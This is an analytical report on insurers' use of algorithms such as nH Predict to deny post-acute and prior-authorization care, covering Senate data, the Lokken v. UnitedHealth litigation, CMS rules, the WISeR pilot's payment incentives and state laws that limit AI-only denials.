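The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers and published its findings in October 2024. The staff examined post-acute care, which is care in a facility after a hospital stay. These facilities include skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals for intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals for patients with several serious conditions. The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially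 denied. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the subcommittee's figures for each type of facility.

| Insurer and type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Humana, all post-acute care | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| CVS, all post-acute care | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| UnitedHealth, nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
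| Humana, nursing facilities only | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing facilities only | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold in three years. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the change could not be seen in the figures that insurers had to publish. But UnitedHealth started far below its two competitors, and even in 2022 its combined rate was slightly lower than theirs.

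These numbers are weak evidence about nH Predict because they cover requests to enter a facility, while complaints about the program mainly concern how soon coverage ends. However, a UnitedHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided admissions.

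Two other facts also make it harder to blame nH Predict for the rise in denials. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. And UnitedHealth's denial rate rose from 43.6 to 71.4 percent at rehabilitation hospitals and from 53.7 to 83.7 percent at long-term hospitals, although a naviHealth witness has since sworn that the company does not use nH Predict for either kind of hospital. These hospitals account for about 40 percent of the increase in denials from 2019 to 2022, so if the witness is right, something else caused a large part of it.

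Other software is one possibility. In early 2021, UnitedHealth tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviews became faster, and denials rose because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Late in 2022, another group of employees discussed using machine learning to flag cases in which patients were likely to appeal, saying they wanted to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee's staff worried that the company would correct only the denials that patients were likely to appeal, leaving those who don't appeal worse off.

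A more recent report from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers. naviHealth handled half of all requests for nursing facilities and denied 14 percent, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent and other contractors denied 9 percent. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97 percent of them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

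Insurers overturn almost every denial that patients appeal, which makes the first review hard to defend. Widespread error could explain this, but so could the appeals process. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may therefore prefer to give in to the few patients who appeal. Although this would hardly excuse the insurers, it would make the reversal rate a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

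### The "90 percent error rate"

The patients' complaint says that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, which accounts of the lawsuit often repeat as a claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time. An article in the AI Incident Database describes how the patients infer from those reversals that the algorithm is faulty. But as The Hospitalist noted, the complaint also says that only 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so the reversal rate is nearly useless as an error rate.

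If the 0.2 percent in the complaint is the share of denials that patients appeal, the complaint's figures fit almost any wrongful denial rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and nobody would review the other 99,800. The wrongful denial rate would be 0.18 percent if all the unreviewed denials were correct and 99.98 percent if all of them were wrong.

The same calculation works for any insurer. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *v* the share of appeals they win and *r* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The wrongful denial rate is then *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *r*. With the complaint's numbers, the rate is 0.0018 + 0.998 × *r*, so it depends almost entirely on *r*, which can't be determined from appeals. The rate would be 90 percent only if patients who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did. Some surely did, since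 people recovering from a stroke may be too ill to appeal, but patients probably appeal more often when they expect to win.

The range is also based on the assumption that every appeal is decided correctly. Millam lost twice before winning, and Walter's insurer might have reversed its decision sooner if it had received better records.

More appeals would narrow the range of possible error rates somewhat. In the inspector general's data, patients appealed 18 percent of nursing-facility denials and won 95 percent of those appeals. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of the denials were wrong, and at most 99 percent. Checking a sample of all denials, including those that patients never appealed, is much more informative. According to the Senate subcommittee, the inspector general did this for 2019 and found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare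 Advantage insurers had denied met Medicare's rules. That sample covered many services and insurers, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict, but a similar review of nH Predict denials could.

None of this would measure nH Predict's accuracy, because the program forecasts how many days of care a patient will need and people issue the denials. A forecast of 17 days for a patient who needs 19 is quite accurate, but stopping payment on day 17 would still be wrong.

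### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on behalf of Medicare Advantage members nationwide. They alleged breach of contract, breach of the implied duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Georgetown Law's tracker of health lawsuits.

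In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because the federal Medicare Act displaced them. Congress wanted national standards for these plans, so a patient generally can't use a state's insurance law to challenge how a plan applies Medicare's coverage rules. The two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered. Tunheim later confirmed that the patients could sue only over terms in those documents.

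The outcome of the lawsuit therefore depends on nearly the same question as the one against Cigna, though the Cigna plaintiffs rely on ERISA and these patients on ordinary contract law. In its latest formal answer, the *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies any liability.

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence, into two parts. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and UnitedHealth would then have asked for judgment before handing over anything about other members. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025, finding that splitting discovery would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial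 case*. The refusal matters because evidence of a company-wide target is unlikely to appear in one patient's file.

The two sides continued to dispute documents. On March 9, 2026, Elkins ruled on seven groups of requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must provide | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since 2017, and documents analyzing or discussing nH Predict | Material on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, and on compliance with general medical standards |
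| Development | Records of how nH Predict works and what it was for, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind the program |
| Money | Records of the naviHealth purchase that concern post-acute claims or expected savings on them | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into AI and post-acute claims | Internal investigations |
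| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI review board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Cutoff notices | Names of staff who handled notices for 300 members, and of those who trained staff on nH Predict | Names of all staff, who number in the thousands |

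Without the source code and data, the patients can't rerun the forecasts or test whether they were biased toward short stays, which makes it harder to judge how good nH Predict is. This matters less for the contract claims, since letting even a perfectly accurate program decide would break a promise that doctors decide. The staff records are more useful for those claims because they could show whether doctors who approved longer stays received worse evaluations. The people responsible for the 300 members' notices can also testify about whether they felt free to depart from the forecast. The review board's records should show what UnitedHealth knew about the program's effect on decisions. The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days, though InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported a later deadline.

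The next big decision is whether the patients may represent a nationwide class. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for their request. UnitedHealth's response was due in March 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may have moved, because on September 1, 2026, Elkins gave the patients' experts another month, until October 14, and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

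At the same hearing, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense that could decide how much money is at stake. The patients argue, among other things, that members paid for review by doctors, did not get it, and so overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls this a "price premium". The theory would help them win approval for a class, because they could seek the same kind of damages for every member without proving which denials were wrong. UnitedHealth's defense is the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts refuse damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS each year. If the defense succeeds, the patients can still seek compensation for broken promises in individual cases, but those losses differ from patient to patient, which is the same obstacle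 to a class as in the Cigna case.

Patients have brought a similar case against Humana, Barrows v. Humana, in federal court in western Kentucky. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker listed it as still at the briefing stage in May 2025.

### What CMS requires

Medicare patients had a right to individual assessment long before nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge ruled that the government could not let its contractors use blanket rules to deny physical therapy in nursing homes, because each patient was entitled to a decision on the facts of the case. CMS applied the same idea to software in a rule issued in April 2023 and effective in 2024. Under the rule, a Medicare Advantage insurer must decide medical necessity from each patient's circumstances and may not rely on an algorithm that does not account for those circumstances. The insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular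 setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting.

The rule also requires a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. CMS told Ross and Herman that insurers may use programs like nH Predict to help predict a length of stay, but that they cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. A February 2024 CMS memo repeated that AI may assist with such predictions.

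The cutoff in Walter's case would now be illegal if the forecast was the only reason for it, but a medical director reviewed her file and concluded, partly because of the forecast, that she had recovered. An insurer can also argue that nH Predict accounts for individual circumstances because it uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The rule does not specify how much weight a doctor may give the forecast or address performance targets. The Senate subcommittee similarly criticized CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the doctor's view of the patient. It recommended that insurers' utilization review committees, which are already required, write rules to prevent this.

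CMS has since done more about data and appeals than about algorithms. In a separate rule in early 2024, it declined to require insurers to report which AI tools they used in a prior authorization decision, reasoning that the effort would outweigh the benefit. In November 2024, it proposed requiring plans that use AI or other automated systems to ensure equitable access to services, but left the proposal out of the final rule in April 2025. Since 2025, another change has let patients who miss the deadline for a fast appeal against the end of nursing-facility coverage go to an independent reviewer instead of back to the insurer.

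CMS at first refused to require reports of denials by type of service. It then began a pilot in 2026 and expects to make the reports mandatory from 2027, according to KFF, though the data will not be available for several years. Such reports would have shown UnitedHealth's ninefold increase while it was happening. CMS also began auditing compliance with the new coverage rules in 2024, using doctors to review denied requests, but it did not say how many requests they would review.

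The inspector general's figures for naviHealth come from June 2024, when the new rule had been in force for about six months. They concern admissions, and there are no comparable national figures for coverage that ends during a stay. In July 2026, two senators asked UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS for figures on these cutoffs (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office). In the published letter, addressed to Humana, they ask how many cutoff notices the company has issued since 2023, how long patients had been in the facility, and how often patients who won an appeal then received another notice.

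## The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot in which private technology companies review requests for 13 kinds of treatment in traditional Medicare. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers about 6.4 million people in six states, according to the online magazine Think Global Health. A clinician must review every denial to catch wrongful ones, but that clinician works for the company, and CMS pays the company a share of what Medicare saves when a denial stands and nothing for an approval.

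### How a request moves through the pilot

CMS chose Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and assigned one company to each state. The 13 services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), which invited companies to take part, lists the criteria for selecting services. CMS wanted costly, non-emergency treatments that were prone to overuse or fraud and already had written Medicare coverage rules. The pilot does not change those rules.

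A doctor who plans one of these treatments can either ask the company for approval first or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company has 72 hours to answer a request that it receives directly, and two days if waiting could endanger the patient, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Software may approve a request without human review, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review a request before the company denies it. The doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

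Medicare's regional claims processors, which are private insurers, still pay or refuse the bill, but they must follow the company's decision. They must also get a tracking number from Medicare's claims system for each request, which can take 24 to 36 hours, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026).

After a denial, the doctor may still provide the treatment if they first warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay. If Medicare then refuses the claim, the doctor or patient can appeal. Neither can appeal before the treatment, so a patient who can't risk the bill has to rely on a resubmission succeeding.

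### What a company earns from a denial

CMS calculates the payment for each denial from four numbers, which CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *s* × *q*

Here *B* is the average amount that Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, and *d* is a discount for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If Medicare refused 3 percent of such claims before the pilot, the payment falls by 3 percent. The company's share of the savings is *s*, and *q* is a quality multiplier that depends on how accurate and timely its decisions are. The share can be as much as 20 percent, according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot.)

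Suppose Medicare usually spends $10,000 on a treatment and the company's share is 20 percent. Leaving out the small discount, the company earns $2,000 if it denies the request and the denial stands. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the Data Reporting Guide that EFF obtained from CMS, so a company with poor scores would still earn $1,800 to $1,900. If the company approves the request, it earns nothing and must pay for the review.

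CMS argues that its rules discourage wrongful denials. The company has to review every resubmission at its own expense, but it gets only one payment per patient and treatment in any 120-day period, and it loses that payment if the doctor later wins approval or an appeal. These rules should work reasonably well for cheap treatments. At a 20 percent share, the company would earn $100 for denying a $500 injection, and two reviews would use up most or all of that if each costs $40 to $50, as PHTI estimates for insurers. Denying the $10,000 treatment would earn it $2,000, enough to cover at least 40 reviews.

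The loss of payment after a successful appeal is probably a small penalty. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, patients and doctors appealed 6.4 percent of denials and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose fewer than two payments in a hundred. Resubmitting a request is much easier than appealing, so it presumably reverses more denials.

The quality penalty is also small compared with what extra denials could bring in. Suppose a company correctly denies 1,000 requests for $10,000 treatments in a year and earns $2 million, or $2,000 per denial. If it adds 200 wrongful denials that nobody overturns, and CMS cuts its quality multiplier by the full 10 percent, it earns $1,800 for each of 1,200 denials, or $2.16 million. At that penalty, the company comes out ahead once wrongful denials exceed about 11 percent of the correct ones. CMS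 can also withhold payments or expel a company from the pilot, which would deter wrongful denials far more strongly, but its auditors would first have to find them.

The regional claims processors have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. Medicare does pay recovery auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but these contractors examine claims only after Medicare has paid. A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps the entire saving from a denial, which is a stronger incentive than a 20 percent share. However, its members can switch plans if it treats them badly, while people in traditional Medicare can't choose which company reviews their requests.

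None of this proves that any company has denied care for money. The payment goes to the company, not to the clinician who reviews the request, but the company hires that clinician and sets the workload. The targets naviHealth set for its case managers are an example of how a company can pass its financial interest on to the staff who review cases.

### Denials in the released records

EFF requested records in January 2026 and sued in March. It published about 1,000 pages in September and over 800 more in October. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes the September release. The records include contracts, weekly status reports, complaints from doctors and letters from CMS to the companies.

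Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, denied more requests than it approved, a much higher rate than the roughly 23 percent denied by traditional Medicare's older programs in 2024.

These numbers are a good reason to check Virtix's decisions, but they don't show how many were wrong. CMS chose the treatments because it suspected overuse, so an accurate reviewer would deny requests for them more often than medical requests in general. Many doctors were also submitting the paperwork for the first time, so some denials were probably due to paperwork errors. If the status reports count each resubmission separately, one patient whose doctor tried three times could account for three denials.

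An audit of a random sample of denials would give a wrongful denial rate. CMS says it audits the companies' decisions and includes the results in their quality scores, but EFF reported no such rate from the records. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot and asked for answers by July 15 (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

### Late answers and missing letters

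The records contain much stronger evidence of delay. Companies missed the 72-hour deadline for a significant number of requests in the first months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS had named the companies on November 6, 2025, less than two months before the pilot began. Doctors and one of the companies warned that they needed more time, but CMS refused to postpone the start.

That company was Innovaccer, which handles the pilot in Ohio. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It wrote that, because a delay was not an option, "auto-affirming is the only path available". Innovaccer had still not finished some features in April.

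In a March 2026 survey about Innovaccer, medical providers complained of waiting weeks for answers. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number while patients' operations were canceled. Another reported watching three patients cry while they waited for a procedure to repair fractured vertebrae. If Innovaccer was still automatically approving every request at that point, the approvals should have been fast, and no one had any reason to withhold them.

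CMS confronted four of the six companies between February and March. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters and the replies.

| Company and state | What CMS wrote | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes of the backlog |
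| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal had missed an extended deadline of February 5. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payments | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month after the others. The problems were technical, did not affect clinical review, and its work met the deadlines by February 28 |
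| Virtix, Washington | March 17: some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and there were "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix suggests that a company may have denied requests it should have approved. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but this was for missing the 72-hour deadline. The law firm Parker Poe pointed out in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) that CMS's findings were about Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI. The letters show that CMS was watching the companies closely, but a wrongful denial is much harder to detect than a late answer because someone has to read the medical record rather than check a log.

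The payment formula does not explain the delays well either, since a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered. A hurried launch is the more likely cause. A long delay can still harm a patient as much as a denial. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. The state hospital association ran the survey, and its members dislike the extra paperwork, but the result is consistent with CMS's complaints about Virtix.

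Even when it works, the approval system adds a burden. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for the spinal injections he has had every quarter for several years. In February, his clinic told him he now needed approval, so he had to go home and come back about a month later. The clinic later asked him to make another trip to fill out a form about how he felt, but he didn't go.

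### The Texas approval figures

According to unnamed officials cited in EFF's complaint, 62 percent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 percent were approved "once a human reviews them". These figures might seem to show that human review works. The complaint takes them from a March 2026 article by Rebecca Adams for WP Intelligence, a Washington Post service. Think Global Health repeats the figures from EFF's lawsuit, so its account is not independent confirmation.

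These figures can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about the first review. In one reading, software approves 62 of every 100 requests and passes the other 38 to clinicians before anyone receives a decision. The clinicians approve 22 of the 38 and deny 16. If all 38 count as recommended denials, the override rate is 58 percent. That would be good evidence that the clinicians' review is more than nominal, especially since the company could have earned money by denying those 22 requests.

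In the second reading, the company denies 38 of every 100 requests, and doctors then resubmit many of those 38, perhaps with more documents or after talking with a clinician at the company. Under CMS's rules, a clinician must already have reviewed all 38 denials. The company would then have reversed more than half of them on a second review, and the patients would have had to wait for that review.

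EFF's wording fits the first reading better, because it places human review after the initial result. CMS's rule also requires human review before a denial goes out. But without definitions of "initially approved" and "reviewed", the figures are weak evidence that review works. They also don't show whether the remaining 16 percent of requests should have been denied.

EFF, by contrast, compared the same figures with Medicare Advantage's approval rate of more than 92 percent and concluded that the pilot's AI seemed to be denying care at disproportionately high rates. That comparison is unfair because Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a much wider range of care. Traditional Medicare's older programs are a better comparison. They denied about 23 percent of requests, which is less than the 38 percent that the pilot in Texas did not approve at first but more than the 16 percent it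 denied in the end.

### Who decides, and how much the AI does

CMS says a licensed clinician at the company makes every decision to deny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional claims processors to the companies.

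An anonymous software engineer at one of the companies gave Think Global Health a quite different account, saying that CMS employees make the final decision to approve or deny and that the AI does little more than the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades. The article also says that Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma, suggested that CMS has authority over denials. But in the comment it quotes, Friese said only that CMS tracks the numbers.

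The official account is more likely to be right about who is responsible, because it matches the published rules and GAO's reading of them. The engineer may have seen CMS staff step in on disputed requests during the difficult first months, but one anonymous source is not enough to show that the pilot normally works this way.

The engineer could still be right about the technology, since AI seems to do more of the work at some companies than at others. Friese said that Humata approves 88 percent of requests immediately and that a doctor and a nurse review the rest, approving many of them. If so, software probably handles most of the work in Oklahoma. In Ohio, Innovaccer's plan to approve everything did not require AI.

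For denials, what the clinician sees before deciding matters more. A clinician who starts from the software's proposed denial may simply accept it, a tendency called automation bias. CMS's public rules require a clinician's review but do not specify how long it should take or whether the clinician must open the full record. EFF asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias and invented facts. After the first release of records, EFF still described the AI systems as largely unknown.

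### CMS's case and the first results

CMS mainly argues that Medicare pays for a lot of care that doesn't help patients and may harm them. It cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on such low-value services in 2022. An unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection, so refusing to pay for it may protect the patient as well as save money. CMS also plans to exempt doctors who regularly meet the coverage criteria, and it has considered requiring a 90 percent approval rate for the exemption.

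Decent evidence suggests that prior authorization can reduce spending in traditional Medicare. After CMS introduced it for five kinds of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell by nearly a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of Medicare's prior authorization program for ambulance transport found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But regional claims processors reviewed the requests in those programs, and they had no share in the savings. The programs' results therefore can't show that reviewers will be equally careful when their employer earns money from denials.

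Early results suggest that WISeR is also reducing the use of the treatments it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. In the pilot's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the six pilot states relative to other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services outside the pilot showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger.

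This is the best available evidence that the pilot changes what doctors do, but it can't show whether patients are better off. The number of injections would fall with correct denials, wrongful denials, long delays, or patients like Curry deciding another trip isn't worth it. Levin-Scherz notes that some patients might benefit even from treatments that experts generally consider low-value. To find out how many patients lost care they needed, researchers would have to follow the patients or examine a sample of their records.

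The pilot may also save less than CMS first hoped on skin substitutes, one of its main targets, because CMS separately introduced a flat Medicare price for these products on the day WISeR began. Think Global Health reports that the new price should cut spending on them by 90 percent and save nearly $20 billion a year without any review of individual requests.

### GAO's finding and the votes in Congress

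In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can use a special procedure to overturn them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, replied that its notice announcing the pilot was only guidance, and that the pilot was voluntary and did not change what Medicare covers.

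GAO disagreed on May 12, 2026. It reasoned that the companies could choose whether to take part, but doctors in the six states had to accept a company's review either before treatment or before payment. The notice also gave the decisions to new reviewers who used new technology and had a financial interest in the outcome, which could change whether Medicare approved a claim. GAO therefore found that the notice was a rule and that CMS should have sent it to Congress. It did not find that anyone had wrongly lost coverage, and it called the pilot's eventual effect on decisions unclear.

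Senator Ron Wyden then tried to use the special procedure to repeal the pilot. On July 16, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot had also met opposition in the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which in June had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare.

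That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop WISeR. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services. Its internal plan from June 2025 listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, although some of these would need much faster decisions than the treatments now in the pilot.

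## State laws against denial by AI alone

In September 2024, a year and a half after the first reports about Cigna, California enacted SB 1120, which bars software from denying care on medical grounds. Eleven other states have since passed laws with a similar aim. Most of them let software recommend a denial but require a person to take part in the decision. How much that person has to do depends on each statute's wording, such as "sole basis" or "independent medical judgment".

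### California's SB 1120

SB 1120 has applied since January 1, 2025, according to *This new year California imposes guardrails on the use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. It covers review before, during and after treatment. It also covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 1120*, 2024). An insurer therefore can't avoid the law by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its software is not AI.

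SB 1120 keeps California's older rule that only a qualified clinician may refuse or change a request as medically unnecessary, and adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on those grounds. It also requires the clinician to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

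California lawmakers began with a weaker rule. *SB 1120*, a State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a duty to have a licensed physician supervise decisions based on AI. Under that rule, one physician could supervise thousands of denials by looking at a few of them, whereas the final text requires a clinician to consider each patient's case.

Software can probably still approve requests on its own. One sentence in the law reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which would seem to include approvals, but it refers back to the older rule, which restricts only refusals and changes.

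The law also requires the software to use the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the provider describes and other relevant information in the record, again "as applicable", and forbids it to rely "solely on a group dataset". A program that looks at two billing codes would have trouble meeting this requirement, while one like nH Predict would meet it easily because it also uses the patient's own diagnosis and abilities.

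State regulators may inspect the software. A health plan must file its review procedures with the state, including how it uses and oversees the software, and must give them to anyone who asks. It must periodically review the software's performance. The regulator checks compliance during its regular on-site surveys and can fine a plan for each failure. A willful violation of the state's health plan act is a crime, according to CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024).

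### Which states have such laws

Published counts range from four states to "more than a dozen" because they differ in what they include. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) named four states that had passed laws on insurers' use of AI by August of that year: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) covers a single year. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* counts "at least nine states", including states where a bill was only pending. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on an NAIC model bulletin by April 2026, according to KFF, but the bulletin explains how existing law applies to AI and creates no new law.

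The largest count of enacted laws comes from RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a trade article that adds six states with earlier laws to the seven from 2026. Connecticut, one of the six, probably doesn't belong there. RISE does not name the Connecticut law, but it is probably SB 10 of 2025. The bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2025) analyzed an earlier version of that bill and listed the use of AI in place of a clinical reviewer among its subjects. The final act deals with mental health coverage, drug rules, premiums, anesthesia and hospital fees, and its official summary, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Health Insurance and Patient Protection* (2025), does not mention AI.

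Without Connecticut, twelve states remain. They include Arizona, although its law never mentions AI. The new Illinois law is about downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at the rate for a simpler service than the one the doctor billed. An older Illinois law allows only a "clinical peer", meaning a comparable clinician, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from downcoding a claim on the basis of AI alone, so it would be a thirteenth state if the count included downcoding.

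The table sorts the twelve laws by the kind of limit they set. The rows for Washington, Iowa, Colorado, Georgia, Utah and Illinois come from Becker's, RISE and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). The other rows come from the bills. "Named records" means the law lists what the reviewer or the software must consider.

| State and law | In force from | Limit on the decision | Disclosure, reports and audits |
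|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify; clinician decides; named records for reviewer and software | Inspection; procedures available to the public |
| Texas SB 815 | September 1, 2025 | Automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Audit at any time |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 1, 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify; named records for software | Quarterly report on software used in denials; inspection |
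| Nebraska LB 77 | January 1, 2026 | AI may not be the "sole basis"; clinician decides | Disclosure to regulator, doctors, patients and public; audit at any time |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | AI may not be the sole means; clinician decides; named records for reviewer and software | Yearly report on denials aided by AI; audit |
| Arizona HB 2175 | After June 30, 2026 | Independent judgment | None |
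| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis; clinician decides | None specific to AI |
| Alabama SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Named records for software | Yearly certification to regulator |
| Colorado HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | No denial on AI output alone; named records for software | Periodic accuracy audits |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | No denial on AI output alone; clinician takes part | No explicit duty to tell patients or doctors |
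| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Independent judgment | Disclosure to regulator, doctors and patients |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | A person makes or reviews each downcoding decision | None listed |

The Texas law applies only to plans issued or renewed on or after January 1, 2026. Maryland's row follows the House-passed text of the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025). The bill later became Chapter 747 of that year's laws, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025).

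Accounts of Alabama's law differ. The bill as introduced (Alabama Legislature, *SB63*, 2026) prohibited insurers from relying only on AI and required them to disclose its use to members. Becker's reports that both rules are in the final law, but KFF mentions neither. The final text (Alabama Legislature, *SB63*) requires an insurer that uses AI to base its decision on the patient's medical history, circumstances and record, so the table lists only that limit.

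### A doctor who signs after two seconds

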